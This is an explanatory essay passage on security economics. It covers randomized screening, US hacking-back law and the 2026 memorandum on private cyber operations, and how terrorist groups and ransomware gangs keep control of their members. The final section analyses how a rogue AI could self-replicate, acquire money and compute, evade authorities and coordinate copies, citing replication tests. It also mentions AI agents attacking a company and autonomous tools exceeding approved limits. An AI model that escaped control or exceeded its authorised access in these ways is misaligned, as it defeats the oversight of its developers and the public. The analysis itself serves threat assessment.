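An attacker can learn a fixed threshold by reading it or by trial and error. Publishing a random rule need not help an attacker, provided that the odds are set correctly and each day's draw stays secret. The law often requires officials to treat people alike, and a lottery can meet that requirement and still be unpredictable. A duty to publish screening rules therefore need not make a defender much less effective.

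Randomization does not work for absolute prohibitions. An army can't decide at random whether to obey the laws of war, so an enemy who knows the army's limits can count on them, much as a user can study an AI model's published rules.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Passengers could not check whether CAPPS used a forbidden characteristic, but outsiders can compare a published lottery with the searches officers make. Secret patrols may also deter fewer people. Security experts told Taylor and colleagues that ARMOR's visibility helped with deterrence. The system had appeared on television and in *Newsweek*, but its schedules were already designed for an attacker who had learned the odds.

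Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from the defender. The US government had tested the Secure 1000, a full-body airport scanner, without letting independent experts examine it. According to UC San Diego, researchers bought a surplus machine on eBay and found blind spots that an attacker who studied the scanner could exploit. They called for public, independent tests. Public testing can expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it, but the eBay purchase suggests that attackers could have found these flaws anyway.

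### Where the model can fail

Some attackers can't observe the odds, especially if the guards are undercover. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that in many security games the best strategy against an attacker who can observe the odds is also a sound one against an attacker who can't. The proof requires that a guard who can cover several targets can also choose to cover only some of them. Road checkpoints meet this condition, but air marshals may not, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back.

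The result held in almost all of their simulated games even without this condition. It failed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as al-Qaeda did in September 2001. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) notes that most models still assume a single target and a fixed capacity to attack, assumptions that rarely hold in practice. It develops methods for a defender to adjust as the scale of attacks changes.

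A defender who isn't sure what an attacker can see may do better to assume the attacker sees everything. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) makes this assumption, though real attackers probably couldn't work out the defender's full strategy. Overestimating attackers may waste some resources, but a defender who underestimates them can suffer losses he never planned for.

Mistakes about what the attacker wants can be more serious. In the guard example, the two-thirds rule limits the expected loss to 4/3 whatever the attacker prefers, because the expected loss is the same at both targets. But a defender who believes the attacker values both targets equally could guard A only 51% of the time, expecting him to choose B, where the average loss is 1.02. If the attacker slightly prefers A, he goes there instead and the average loss is 1.96. Compared with the two-thirds rule, the defender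 has risked losing about 0.6 more for a chance of losing about 0.3 less.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this problem arises in almost all games where the best commitment is random, because the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. The main exception is a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, as in the original guard example. Deployed security games are usually not zero-sum, since a terrorist may value publicity even if the police catch him. The damage can still be small in practice. Taylor and colleagues found that ARMOR's dog patrols did about equally well however attackers chose between equally good targets.

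Attackers also differ in how much risk they will take. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studied this using data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. In the model, more cautious poachers spread their attacks over more places, so rangers should redistribute their patrols. A schedule that accounted for both sides' attitudes to risk could give the rangers better results than one that ignored them.

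## The ban on hacking back and its partial relaxation in 2026

Computer criminals can also rely on an absolute ban on hacking back. Hacking back means entering or disrupting, without the owner's permission, computers that an attacker owns or uses. American law lets a company remove intruders from its own network but forbids it to follow them onto other people's machines. In August 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a programme in which private companies could hack back under government supervision.

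### What a victim may and may not do

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to deliberately damage one by sending it code. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including many outside the United States, and has no exception for self-defence. Suppose thieves copy a company's customer files to a rented server in Romania, and the company's engineers find the server's password in the thieves' malware. If the engineers log in and wipe the server, they break the same law as the thieves.

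The act exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of an American law enforcement or intelligence agency. With a warrant, the FBI can therefore delete malware from a stranger's computer, while a security company can't. The exemption doesn't mention companies that help an agency, an omission that became important in 2026.

The information-sharing act of 2015 also lets companies use "defensive measures", but only on their own systems or those of someone who has consented in writing. A measure does not qualify if it destroys, disables or substantially harms anyone else's system, or gives unauthorised access to it. For example, a bank may block an intruder's traffic or lure him into a decoy server, but it may not switch off the outside server he is attacking from.

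Companies can also go to court. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit asks judges for civil orders to take over the internet domains that criminals use to control infected computers. The organisations that run the domain registries carry out the orders, so Microsoft does not have to break into anything.

### Wrong targets and too few police

A victim who hacks back may easily hit the wrong machine. Attack traffic arrives from the last computer in a chain, which often belongs to another victim. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, relayed its traffic through hijacked American home routers. A water company that struck back at the apparent source of an intrusion might have knocked a dental practice offline.

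Even a careful company with a judge's permission can harm bystanders. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company that provides fixed names for computers whose numerical addresses keep changing. Microsoft said criminals were using more than 18,000 names under those domains to control infected machines. It planned to block only those names, but its systems failed to let other traffic through. No-IP said about four million names stopped working, so fewer than one in 200 of them would have been on Microsoft's list. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

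Kaspersky, a Russian security company, estimated that the seizure also disrupted at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups it was tracking. But the court had heard only Microsoft's side before it issued the order, and No-IP said it would have blocked the criminals itself if Microsoft had asked. A company that hacks back without going to court has even less reason to ask a company like No-IP first.

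The main argument against the ban is that the police cannot deal with most cybercrime. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, points out that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the NSA concentrates on foreign intelligence and US Cyber Command on war. Nobody is trying to stop the hundreds of other gangs. Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). Private companies also own most of the world's online infrastructure (Cooley, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*, 2026), so they often see an attack before officials do.

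The shortage of investigators is a lack of resources, which Congress could fix with more funding while keeping the ban. But the ban worsens the effects of the shortage, because victims whom the FBI is too busy to help are not allowed to hack back.

The two sides also disagree about escalation. If an American company breaks into a server that turns out to belong to Russian intelligence, Russia might retaliate against the company or the United States. Uren thinks critics exaggerate this danger. He notes that even WannaCry and NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattacks so far, caused no serious problems for the governments behind them. But these examples mostly show how Western governments respond to attacks, so they are weaker evidence of how Moscow would treat an American firm. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warns that adversaries who work with criminals could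 step up their own campaigns and could target the companies taking part.

### Court-approved clean-ups

The FBI has hacked into victims' computers several times to remove malware, with a judge's permission but without the owners' consent. Until December 2016, a federal magistrate could usually authorise searches only within their own district, one of 94, so cleaning machines across the country could have required dozens of warrants. A rule change that month let one magistrate approve a remote search of hijacked computers in five or more districts.

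| Operation | When the problem came to light | First court approval | Machines cleaned | Did the attackers return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells | January 2021; public on 2 March 2021 | 9 April 2021 | Hundreds of servers | Unknown; the FBI did not fix the flaws |
| Volt Typhoon routers | Microsoft exposed the group on 24 May 2023 | December 2023 | Hundreds of routers | Yes |
| PlugX | Researchers took over a control server in September 2023 | August 2024 | About 4,258 computers | No known return through that server |

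#### Exchange servers

The hackers who attacked Microsoft's Exchange software in early 2021 planted web shells, small programs that let them send commands to a server remotely. Security researchers noticed the attacks in January, and Microsoft released a fix on 2 March. Installing the fix closed the original vulnerability but did not remove any web shell already on the server.

A magistrate in Texas approved the FBI's warrant 38 days after Microsoft's announcement. Agents then used the hackers' passwords to reach each web shell, copied it as evidence and ordered the server to delete it. They didn't repair the software or look for other malware, so an owner who did nothing remained exposed.

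The court seems to have caused little of the delay. During March, owners removed web shells from thousands of servers, and the FBI targeted those that remained. Waiting reduced the number of private computers the government had to enter. It also gave five more weeks of access to the hackers, who could have copied a company's email on the first day, on servers whose owners did nothing. A private firm free to act on 3 March might have prevented some of this, but it would have sent commands to many thousands of strangers' email servers with almost no time for testing.

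#### Routers

The routers Volt Typhoon hijacked were mostly old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The group had been building its network of routers since at least 2022. About six months after Microsoft exposed the group, a court in Texas let the FBI delete the malware and block the routers from contacting the machines that controlled them.

The public record does not show how much of those six months was spent on legal work. Investigators had to map the network, and the FBI tested its commands on the same router models to avoid breaking anyone's internet connection. A company acting without a warrant would have needed to do both.

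The improvement was fragile because restarting a router undid the FBI's block. In December 2023 the American telecoms company Lumen saw the hackers try to break into about 2,100 Netgear devices within a few days, apparently to rebuild the network. That attempt largely failed, but in November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was hijacking old Cisco routers again, many of them in Asia, where an American warrant could not have reached them. The hackers could return because people kept using obsolete equipment, and permission to hack back would not have changed that.

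#### PlugX

In the PlugX case, the law clearly caused a delay. PlugX is a malicious program that Chinese hackers used to control other people's computers, and one version spread by itself on USB sticks. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid about $7 to take over an internet address that this version contacted for instructions. Soon between 90,000 and 100,000 infected machines were contacting that address every day.

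Sekoia discovered that it could order all the infected computers to delete the program. It decided not to, because sending commands to other people's computers might be illegal, and offered the method to national authorities instead. France began a clean-up in July 2024. The FBI obtained the first of nine American warrants in August and finished its clean-up in early January 2025.

American computers therefore stayed infected for at least eleven months after a private company had found a way to clean them. The harm was probably small, since the hackers no longer controlled the address, although someone else might have seized it. Leaving the decision to governments also let each country choose whether to allow the clean-up and how to warn owners. The delay could have been very damaging if the hackers had still been in control.

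The FBI's September 2026 strategy expands this kind of work with a programme for court-authorised remote surveillance and disruption tools, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*.

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The new programme targets the criminals' own systems, mostly abroad, whereas court-approved clean-ups remove malware from victims' computers in the United States. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum with a classified annex, sets out the programme's rules.

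Only American companies may take part. They must pass vetting of their staff, premises and technical record, and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. They may then carry out surveillance operations, which secretly enter a system to collect information, and effects operations, which disrupt, manipulate or destroy systems or data. Companies may make commercial agreements with victims and public agencies to obtain information about attackers, which they use to propose operations.

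Two directors, one from each department, run the programme. They must review every proposed operation, consult each other and approve it in writing before the company acts, so a victim still can't hack back on its own initiative. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) concludes that the programme is closer to specialised government contracting than to hacking back in the usual sense.

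The departments may also require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. Uren describes the bond as compulsory, but the memorandum leaves that choice to the departments.

#### Limits on targets and damage

A company must stop if it discovers it has exceeded what the directors approved, for example by accidentally targeting an American or a computer in the United States. It must then limit the use of any private information it collected and tell the programme's managers, who inform the Justice Department. The operation may already have done harm by then. The rule also gives criminals another reason to rent American servers, as the SolarWinds hackers did. The government can still approve an operation on such a server, but it may need a warrant first.

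The directors cannot approve operations with "Critical Outcomes", meaning those likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. Shutting down a server that criminals are using might have a Critical Outcome if the server were a hijacked hospital computer. The public text does not rule out approval by someone more senior.

The programme excludes state hackers only if their group is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials are to assume that a group is neither unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary. A Russian gang that extorts money for itself and sometimes works for Russian intelligence therefore seems to be a permitted target. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reads the memorandum more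 strictly, as a ban on targeting any group associated with a state.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that the line between independent groups and those tied to a government is especially hard to draw in Russia. CSIS warns that working out a group's ties to a government could take months, and the chance to disrupt the group may be gone by then. The presumption reduces this delay because officials don't have to prove a group's independence. But officials will rely on it most when they know least about the group, which is also when they are most likely to hit a foreign government by mistake.

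Approval could also be slow because officials must first check with the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and several other departments that a company's action won't disrupt an existing operation. The first Trump administration scrapped a similar system of checks in 2018 so that military commanders could act more freely, according to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026). CSIS suggests giving companies a list of permitted targets, which would let officials do some of the checking before an opportunity arises.

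### Doubts about the law and the money

The memorandum requires the programme to comply with the CFAA, an act of Congress that a president can't amend. The programme therefore relies on reading the Act's exception for law enforcement to also cover a private company that acts for the government. Hardy (2026) notes in *Missed the Marque* that no court has tested that reading.

Written approval for each operation strengthens the government's argument, because it makes the company look more like an arm of the FBI. But it may not protect a company whose work goes wrong. Chertoff explains that contractors can lose their immunity from private lawsuits when they do something the government did not specifically order or authorise. The memorandum also does not address state or foreign law. An operation that is legal under US federal law may be a crime in the country where the server is located, and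 the company's employees could face prosecution if they travel there.

AI tools add to this risk. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that autonomous tools may exceed the approved limits faster than people can supervise them. If an AI agent moves from an approved server to an unapproved one, the company could lose both its bond and its best defence in court.

Companies may also have little to gain. Hardy found no apparent financial incentive in the memorandum and doubts it will attract the most skilled firms. The law generally stops agencies from accepting unpaid work, so Chertoff expects later contracts to deal with payment. CSIS says companies also worry about revenge against their staff, particularly from Mexican drug cartels, which the administration also counts as transnational criminal organisations. Congress could reassure companies by giving them temporary legal protection,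 as CSIS recommends, but that would make it harder to hold careless companies accountable.

#### Letters of marque

A rival proposal would pay private hackers out of what they take. The US Constitution lets Congress issue letters of marque, which once authorised private shipowners to capture enemy vessels. A court then decided whether the capture was lawful, and if it was, the captor could keep or sell the ship and its cargo.

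In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, and Representative Tim Burchett proposed a companion bill in the House. Lee promoted the bill by saying participating hackers would be "splitting the profits with the federal government". Hardy wrote in September that the bill was making no progress.

It would have solved two of the programme's problems, since Congress can change the CFAA and a share of the profits would have given companies a reason to join. But it would also have steered them towards whoever has the most money to seize. A gang that locks up hospital computers may do far more harm than an investment scammer but keep less money where anyone can seize it. Large rewards could also make a bond less of a deterrent, because a company hoping to keep half of a $50 million cryptocurrency wallet might risk $1 million without much thought.

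### Progress by late November 2026

The two departments had until 11 October to write the programme's procedures. On 15 October DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that the government was still looking for people to run the programme and had not decided how to pay or protect companies. In late November the administration claimed to have "unleashed vetted American companies" against foreign cybercriminals, in a list of achievements printed in Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026). The list entry names no company or operation, so it is weak evidence that any company had hacked a criminal group by then.

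The first progress report, due in February 2027, will go only to the homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director. Uren wants wider oversight. Trump removed the director, Sean Cairncross, in November, and Jay Clayton is filling in while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits Senate confirmation, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026).

Townhall also quotes FBI director Patel as saying that, in a separate campaign against scam centres, the bureau had seized nearly $17 billion, taken more than 14,000 devices and prevented over $690 million in losses. These are the bureau's own figures, and the last is necessarily an estimate. But they suggest that the government can do a great deal when it assigns people to the work, so the new programme's results should be compared with what the FBI could achieve with the same money.

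### Japan's active cyber defence

Japan has relaxed its own limits without using private hackers. In May 2025 its parliament passed two laws on active cyber defence, which let police and the armed forces enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. The laws also let the government analyse technical data, such as internet addresses, from foreign communications that pass through Japan, and require companies that run critical infrastructure to report intrusions.

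An independent commission must approve in advance each operation against a server. If there is no time to ask, officials may act first and notify the commission afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister before they enter a server in another country.

| | FBI clean-ups | August 2026 memorandum | Japan's 2025 laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the computer | FBI agents | Companies under contract | Police or armed forces |
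| Who approves | A judge | Two government officials | An independent commission |
| Where the computers are | United States | Mainly abroad | Japan and abroad |
| State hackers | Included | Excluded if part of a government or wholly operated by one | Included |
| Approval after the fact | No | No | Yes, if there is no time to ask |

The two countries are trying to fix different problems. The American programme adds people but still requires advance approval, so it should help most against the hundreds of ordinary gangs that the FBI has no time to pursue. Japan's laws add few hackers but let the government act within hours, which matters more when an intruder is about to shut down a port or a power station. Such intruders are also more likely to work for a state, in which case the American programme might have to not act against them.

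Under Japan's approach, entering a server in another country may violate that country's sovereignty. Japanese officials have suggested that necessity could justify it, the same defence Israeli interrogators relied on. A mistaken operation against a server usually does less harm than torture, and officials can often reverse it. But the commission will learn of an urgent operation only after it is over, and mainly from the officials who decided it could not wait.

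## What binds attackers who recognise no law

Criminal hackers need nobody's approval to break into a server, but they have to collect money from victims who have little reason to trust them and share it with partners who can't sue them. Terrorist leaders have to hide from the police while keeping their own members from stealing from them or killing people the leaders don't want killed. These limits reduce what an attacker can achieve with a given amount of money and people, much as legal limits do for a defender.

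The model at the start ignored this. Let k be the share of the attacker's effectiveness left after secrecy, mistrust and lack of support have taken their toll. The chance that the defence holds is then

hR / (hR + k).

With R = 10 and h = 0.3, the defender holds 75% of the time against an attacker who has no such problems (k = 1), but 86% of the time if those problems halve the attacker's effectiveness (k = 0.5). If both sides lose the same share of their effectiveness, the defender holds as often as if neither had lost any.

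### Why terrorists keep records

In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to an explosives expert to complain that the man had been given 75,000 rupees for his family to fly to Egypt, had spent 40,000 and had kept the rest. Shapiro and Siegel (2012) quote the letter in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* and try to explain why people in hiding would put such things in writing.

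Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) describes a principal-agent problem in which terrorist leaders rely on members who may be greedy, lazy or more violent than the leaders want. The Spanish officials who hired gunmen faced the same problem. To control their members, leaders need receipts, reports and messages, any of which could lead the police to them. Marone's review of the book (2014) describes two trade-offs: a group that communicates less is safer, but it wastes more money and has less control over whom its members attack.

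Leaders can't prevent skimming by trusting only devoted members. Shapiro points out that the members who survive longest tend to be less committed, and that handling money also attracts less committed people because it is safer than fighting. In *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel argue that skimming by these middlemen helps explain why attackers are often short of cash when their organisation seems to have plenty.

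Records help because a leader can learn little from one failed attack. The bomber may have been unlucky, or a middleman may have stolen half the budget. An ordinary employer might dismiss the middleman and hire another, but few people are willing to become terrorists, and each new recruit could be an informer. In Shapiro and Siegel's mathematical model, a leader has only two middlemen, one better than the other. He can motivate the better one by threatening to use the worse one for a while after a failure, which implies that a sensible leader will sometimes knowingly employ the worse one. The threat works only if the leader and the middleman both remember what happened, and leaders are often killed or captured, so the group needs records that outlast them.

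Shapiro and Siegel checked 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups active since 1880. In 57 of them the writers described serious conflicts of this kind, and in 25 they mentioned records or other monitoring that could have helped the police. Most of the writers mentioned neither, but people describing their years underground may well leave such details out. ETA is the best example of a group harmed by its own records. In 1986 French police seized a large store of its documents at a chair factory, which led to damaging raids. A year later they caught one of its leaders carrying a chart of the organisation.

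Police pressure can hurt a group even if nobody finds its papers. Suppose a leader demands m reports a month. The group loses L/m to theft and unauthorised attacks, which fall as he checks more often, but each report adds c to the expected loss from capture. The total, L/m + cm, is lowest when m = √(L/c). If better policing makes each report four times as dangerous, the leader should ask for half as many. Losses from theft and unauthorised attacks then double, and so does the total loss.

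The IRA is an awkward case for Shapiro because it reorganised into small cells between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replied that the IRA had adopted new organisational methods and that such innovations are rare. Marone found this answer too brief. A better reply may be that the reorganisation also created an internal security squad to catch informers, and the British army's agent Stakeknife worked in it. The IRA had reduced the danger from captured members by giving a few men knowledge about all the others.

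### Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the cost of brutality

In October 2007 American-led forces near Sinjar, on Iraq's border with Syria, captured papers from the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. Shapiro and Siegel studied 109 of them. The group made anyone who received money sign for it, then sign again to show how he had spent it. Its registers listed incoming fighters by name, with their arrival dates and whether they had come to fight or to die in a suicide attack. In one memo, the group told local leaders to send in their information every week and keep no copy, because of the risk. Yet it asked for more paperwork over time. One financial report from late 2006 covered about two months, and one from early 2007 covered fifteen days.

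These papers come from one part of the organisation, which may have been unusually bureaucratic. But its leaders also had a political reason to keep records. Relations with local people had begun to worsen in the summer of 2006, and receipts let the group show that it was not robbing them. As early as December 2004, al-Qaeda in Iraq had publicly named and disowned men who had taken part in "mugging and looting".

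It had less success restraining its own leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. In *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* (al-Zawahiri, 2005), dated 9 July, bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri criticised him for attacking ordinary Shia Muslims and beheading hostages. He warned that Muslims would "never find palatable" the scenes of slaughter (The Washington Times, 2005), and asked whether the fighters could kill every Shia in Iraq (reprinted in Power Line's *Zawahiri’s Advice*, 2005). His objections were practical. *Zawahiri Letter Summary* notes that he cited the Taliban as a warning, because ordinary Afghans had felt little attachment to their government and did not defend it when the Americans invaded.

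According to *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics* (Garamone, 2005), American forces intercepted the letter before it reached al-Zarqawi. They published it in October. In trying to control a subordinate, al-Zawahiri had given his enemies an account of al-Qaeda's strategy and quarrels. Some people suspected a forgery. *Is al-Zawahiri’s Letter to al-Zarqawi a Fake?* (Jamestown Foundation) discusses that possibility. But a later letter to al-Zarqawi, from a senior al-Qaeda figure called Atiyah, confirmed that the first was genuine, according to *CTC Letter Exposes New Leader* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2010).

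Atiyah was blunter. Writing after al-Zarqawi's men bombed three hotels in Amman, Jordan, in November 2005, he complained that the widening attacks were alienating fellow Sunnis and objected to violence against popular Sunni leaders in Iraq. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, he told al-Zarqawi to follow bin Laden's orders on major questions and to send a messenger to Waziristan, in Pakistan, because the two sides had no reliable way to communicate.

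Killing Sunni leaders did al-Qaeda in Iraq the most damage, though at first it seemed to work. In "Anbar Awakens" (2008), Niel Smith and Sean MacFarland, American officers who served in Ramadi, describe how the group crushed an early tribal movement against it by murdering sheikhs. In August 2006 it killed another sheikh, who had encouraged his tribesmen to join the police, and hid his body to keep his family from giving him the prompt burial that Islam requires. The tribes allied with the Americans the next month.

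The group's brutality gave the tribes a motive to revolt, but they also wanted their smuggling routes back, and earlier revolts had failed because the tribes lacked protection. An attacker who terrorises people may therefore face few consequences until someone else can protect them. The group's successor, the Islamic State, filmed its beheadings and still captured Mosul in 2014, when the Iraqi army fled.

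### Ransomware gangs and their promises

A ransomware gang encrypts a victim's files, steals copies, or both, and demands money. The core members usually write the software and run the website where they publish stolen data. Partners known as affiliates break into victims' systems and normally get 70% to 80% of each ransom. The scheme works only if victims believe the gang will restore or delete their data and affiliates believe it will pay them.

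Neither can go to court, but some underground forums offer hackers a rough substitute by hearing disputes and expelling members who cheat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that the founder of a gang called The Gentlemen seems to have led a team of affiliates for another gang, Qilin, until he and Qilin fell out over an unpaid share. He took his complaint to a forum and lost. He then started his own gang and lured former colleagues by offering them 90% of the takings.

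Gangs also have to avoid attracting too much attention. In May 2021 an affiliate of DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million. DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. Within a week it announced it had lost control of its servers and was closing. The FBI later recovered about half the ransom by value. Unpaid affiliates claimed compensation from a deposit DarkSide had left with a forum.

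Conti, a larger Russian-speaking gang, publicly declared its full support for the Russian government in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Days later someone who sided with Ukraine leaked about 60,000 of the gang's internal messages. The messages showed that it had salaried staff, recruiters and fines for poor work, so Conti, like al-Qaeda in Iraq, had accumulated records that put it in danger. The security company AdvIntel reported that the declaration also cut Conti's income, because victims feared that paying the gang would break sanctions on Russia. The gang stopped using the Conti name that May, and many members moved to other gangs.

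#### When cheating pays

BlackCat's end shows why a gang that has kept its promises may stop doing so. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Change's parent company paid a $22 million ransom, and the affiliate complained on a forum that BlackCat had kept all of it. BlackCat then put up a fake police notice and vanished. The affiliate said he still had the data, and a second gang soon demanded another payment for it.

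If the affiliate's share was the usual 70% to 80%, BlackCat gained about $15 million to $18 million by cheating him. A gang should pay its affiliate if it expects to earn more than that by staying in business. Suppose it makes $2 million a month and has a 95% chance of surviving each month. Its expected future income is $38 million, so it should pay. If the chance falls to 80%, its expected future income is $8 million, so it should keep the money. The FBI had broken into BlackCat's systems two months before the attack, so the gang had good reason to doubt its future. Police pressure can therefore make criminals less trustworthy, which hurts their business but can also hurt victims who have already paid.

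BlackCat also responded to the raid by dropping its ban on attacking hospitals. It kept its ban on targets in Russia and other former Soviet countries, where many ransomware gangs live and rely on the authorities to leave them alone.

Police used mistrust more deliberately against LockBit, then the most active gang. In February 2024 they seized its website and used it to publish information about the gang. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that they also found data victims had paid LockBit to delete. Professional advisers had told victims that LockBit would keep its word because doing so was in its financial interest. LockBit relaunched but has listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026. Researchers cited in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) suggest that affiliates who had moved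 to rivals declined to return.

#### How many victims pay

Coveware helps companies respond to extortion. In the second quarter of 2026, a record low of 19% of its cases ended in payment, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report from its parent company, Veeam. The share rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that about 28% of victims paid in 2025, down from 78.9% in 2022, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

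But Sophos (2026) found that 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, about the same as in the previous four years. The figures differ partly because the 48% covers only victims with encrypted data, while Coveware also counts cases in which hackers only stole data. Only 15% of Coveware's data-theft cases in the second quarter ended in payment. A victim who buys a decryption key can test it at once, but nobody can check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. Victims with encrypted data may also be more desperate because their business may have stopped.

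Victims have good reason to doubt attackers' promises to delete stolen data. In 2026 leaked messages from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. A South African technology company paid The Gentlemen to delete its data, and the gang then started listing the company's clients as victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

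Mistrust has not reduced the number of attacks. Help Net Security reports that gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most recorded in any quarter, though some of these listings may be old or false. Gangs can make up for a low payment rate by attacking more people, and larger payments from the victims who paid kept their total income in 2025 close to its previous level. The ten most active gangs' share of listed victims also fell from 71% to 49% between the first and third quarters, as the business split among more groups. Shutting down one gang matters less if its members can join another within weeks.

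### What a rogue AI would need

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of any lawful owner or user. It could not lose a career or be imprisoned, but it could run only on computers that somebody owns. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs becoming numerous. It estimated that they could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the money criminals take through one common type of email fraud. It also thought they could evade the authorities by spreading over many hidden groups of computers.

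That would be large for a criminal business but small for an AI company. Assuming each specialised chip rents for $2 an hour, $200 million a year would rent about 11,000 chips around the clock, while the leading developers run hundreds of thousands. The 5% figure is also an assumption, and it applies to an agent that can already compete with human gangs. LockBit's experience also suggests that police concentrate on whichever gang grows largest.

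#### What the tests measured

The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, tests some of the necessary abilities with RepliBench. Its tasks cover obtaining computing power and money, getting hold of a model's parameters, setting up a copy on another machine and keeping it running. Success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. When it first published RepliBench, models also had trouble passing financial companies' identity checks.

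UK AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment, with simulated payment and cloud companies where possible, and tested each step separately. It says that failing these tasks is good evidence that a model can't replicate, but passing all of them wouldn't prove that it can. If an AI had to complete four successive steps, with a 60% chance at each, it would succeed 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to 75%. In the real world, though, each failure might alert a cloud company or the police.

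The latest RepliBench results come from the third quarter of 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Live in the Future reports that in tests by Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, the success rate for setting up a working copy of a model on another machine rose from about 6% to 81% in the year to May 2026. But the most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, copied Qwen, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, rather than itself. A Qwen model copied itself in 33% of attempts. A rogue AI whose parameters are locked in its developer's data centre would have to steal them before it could copy itself, or copy a weaker model instead.

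#### Which human limits remain

| Limit | Terrorist group or gang | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Few people are willing, and some may be informers | It can copy itself wherever it finds enough computing power |
| Greed | Middlemen skim money | Copies need no wages, but human helpers do |
| Secrecy | Police can capture letters, chats and accounts | Computer owners can also log what it does |
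| Loss of a member | His knowledge and skills may go with him | Another copy can take over |
| Outsiders' trust | Victims and partners doubt its promises | They have at least as much reason to doubt them |

An AI's ability to copy itself weakens the terrorist's dilemma most. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, leaders tolerate bad middlemen because they have few replacements. An AI with spare computers could replace an unreliable copy in minutes, and its copies would start with the same skills and dispositions.

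Copies of an AI would not necessarily want the same thing. If each cares about its own survival, they are rivals when only one server is available, but they have reason to cooperate if they all want to bring about the same state of the world. Copies can also grow apart as they gather different memories or receive further training. Still, AI agents have already cooperated in practice, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI that wanted to train a more capable successor would have a harder problem, because it could not be sure the successor would share its aims.

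The copies' similarity is also a weakness. If police capture one copy, they can run it thousands of times and learn how the others are likely to respond to a trap. They can also pretend to be a copy, so the real ones would need a way to recognise each other. Secret keys can help, but they can be stolen. In September 2026 a group using the name ShinyHunters claimed to have taken the private keys of a rival gang, Cl0p, and researchers were not sure that the group was the real ShinyHunters.

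Human accomplices could supply an AI with bank accounts, identity documents and rented machines. Some, such as honest freelancers, might not know they were working for an AI. A criminal who did know would have an advantage over it, because whoever controls the AI's computer can copy it, sell it or switch it off. The AI could promise him future profits, but he would have to trust it to pay. The AI would also have to trust him not to take the money and close the account, as BlackCat did to its partner.

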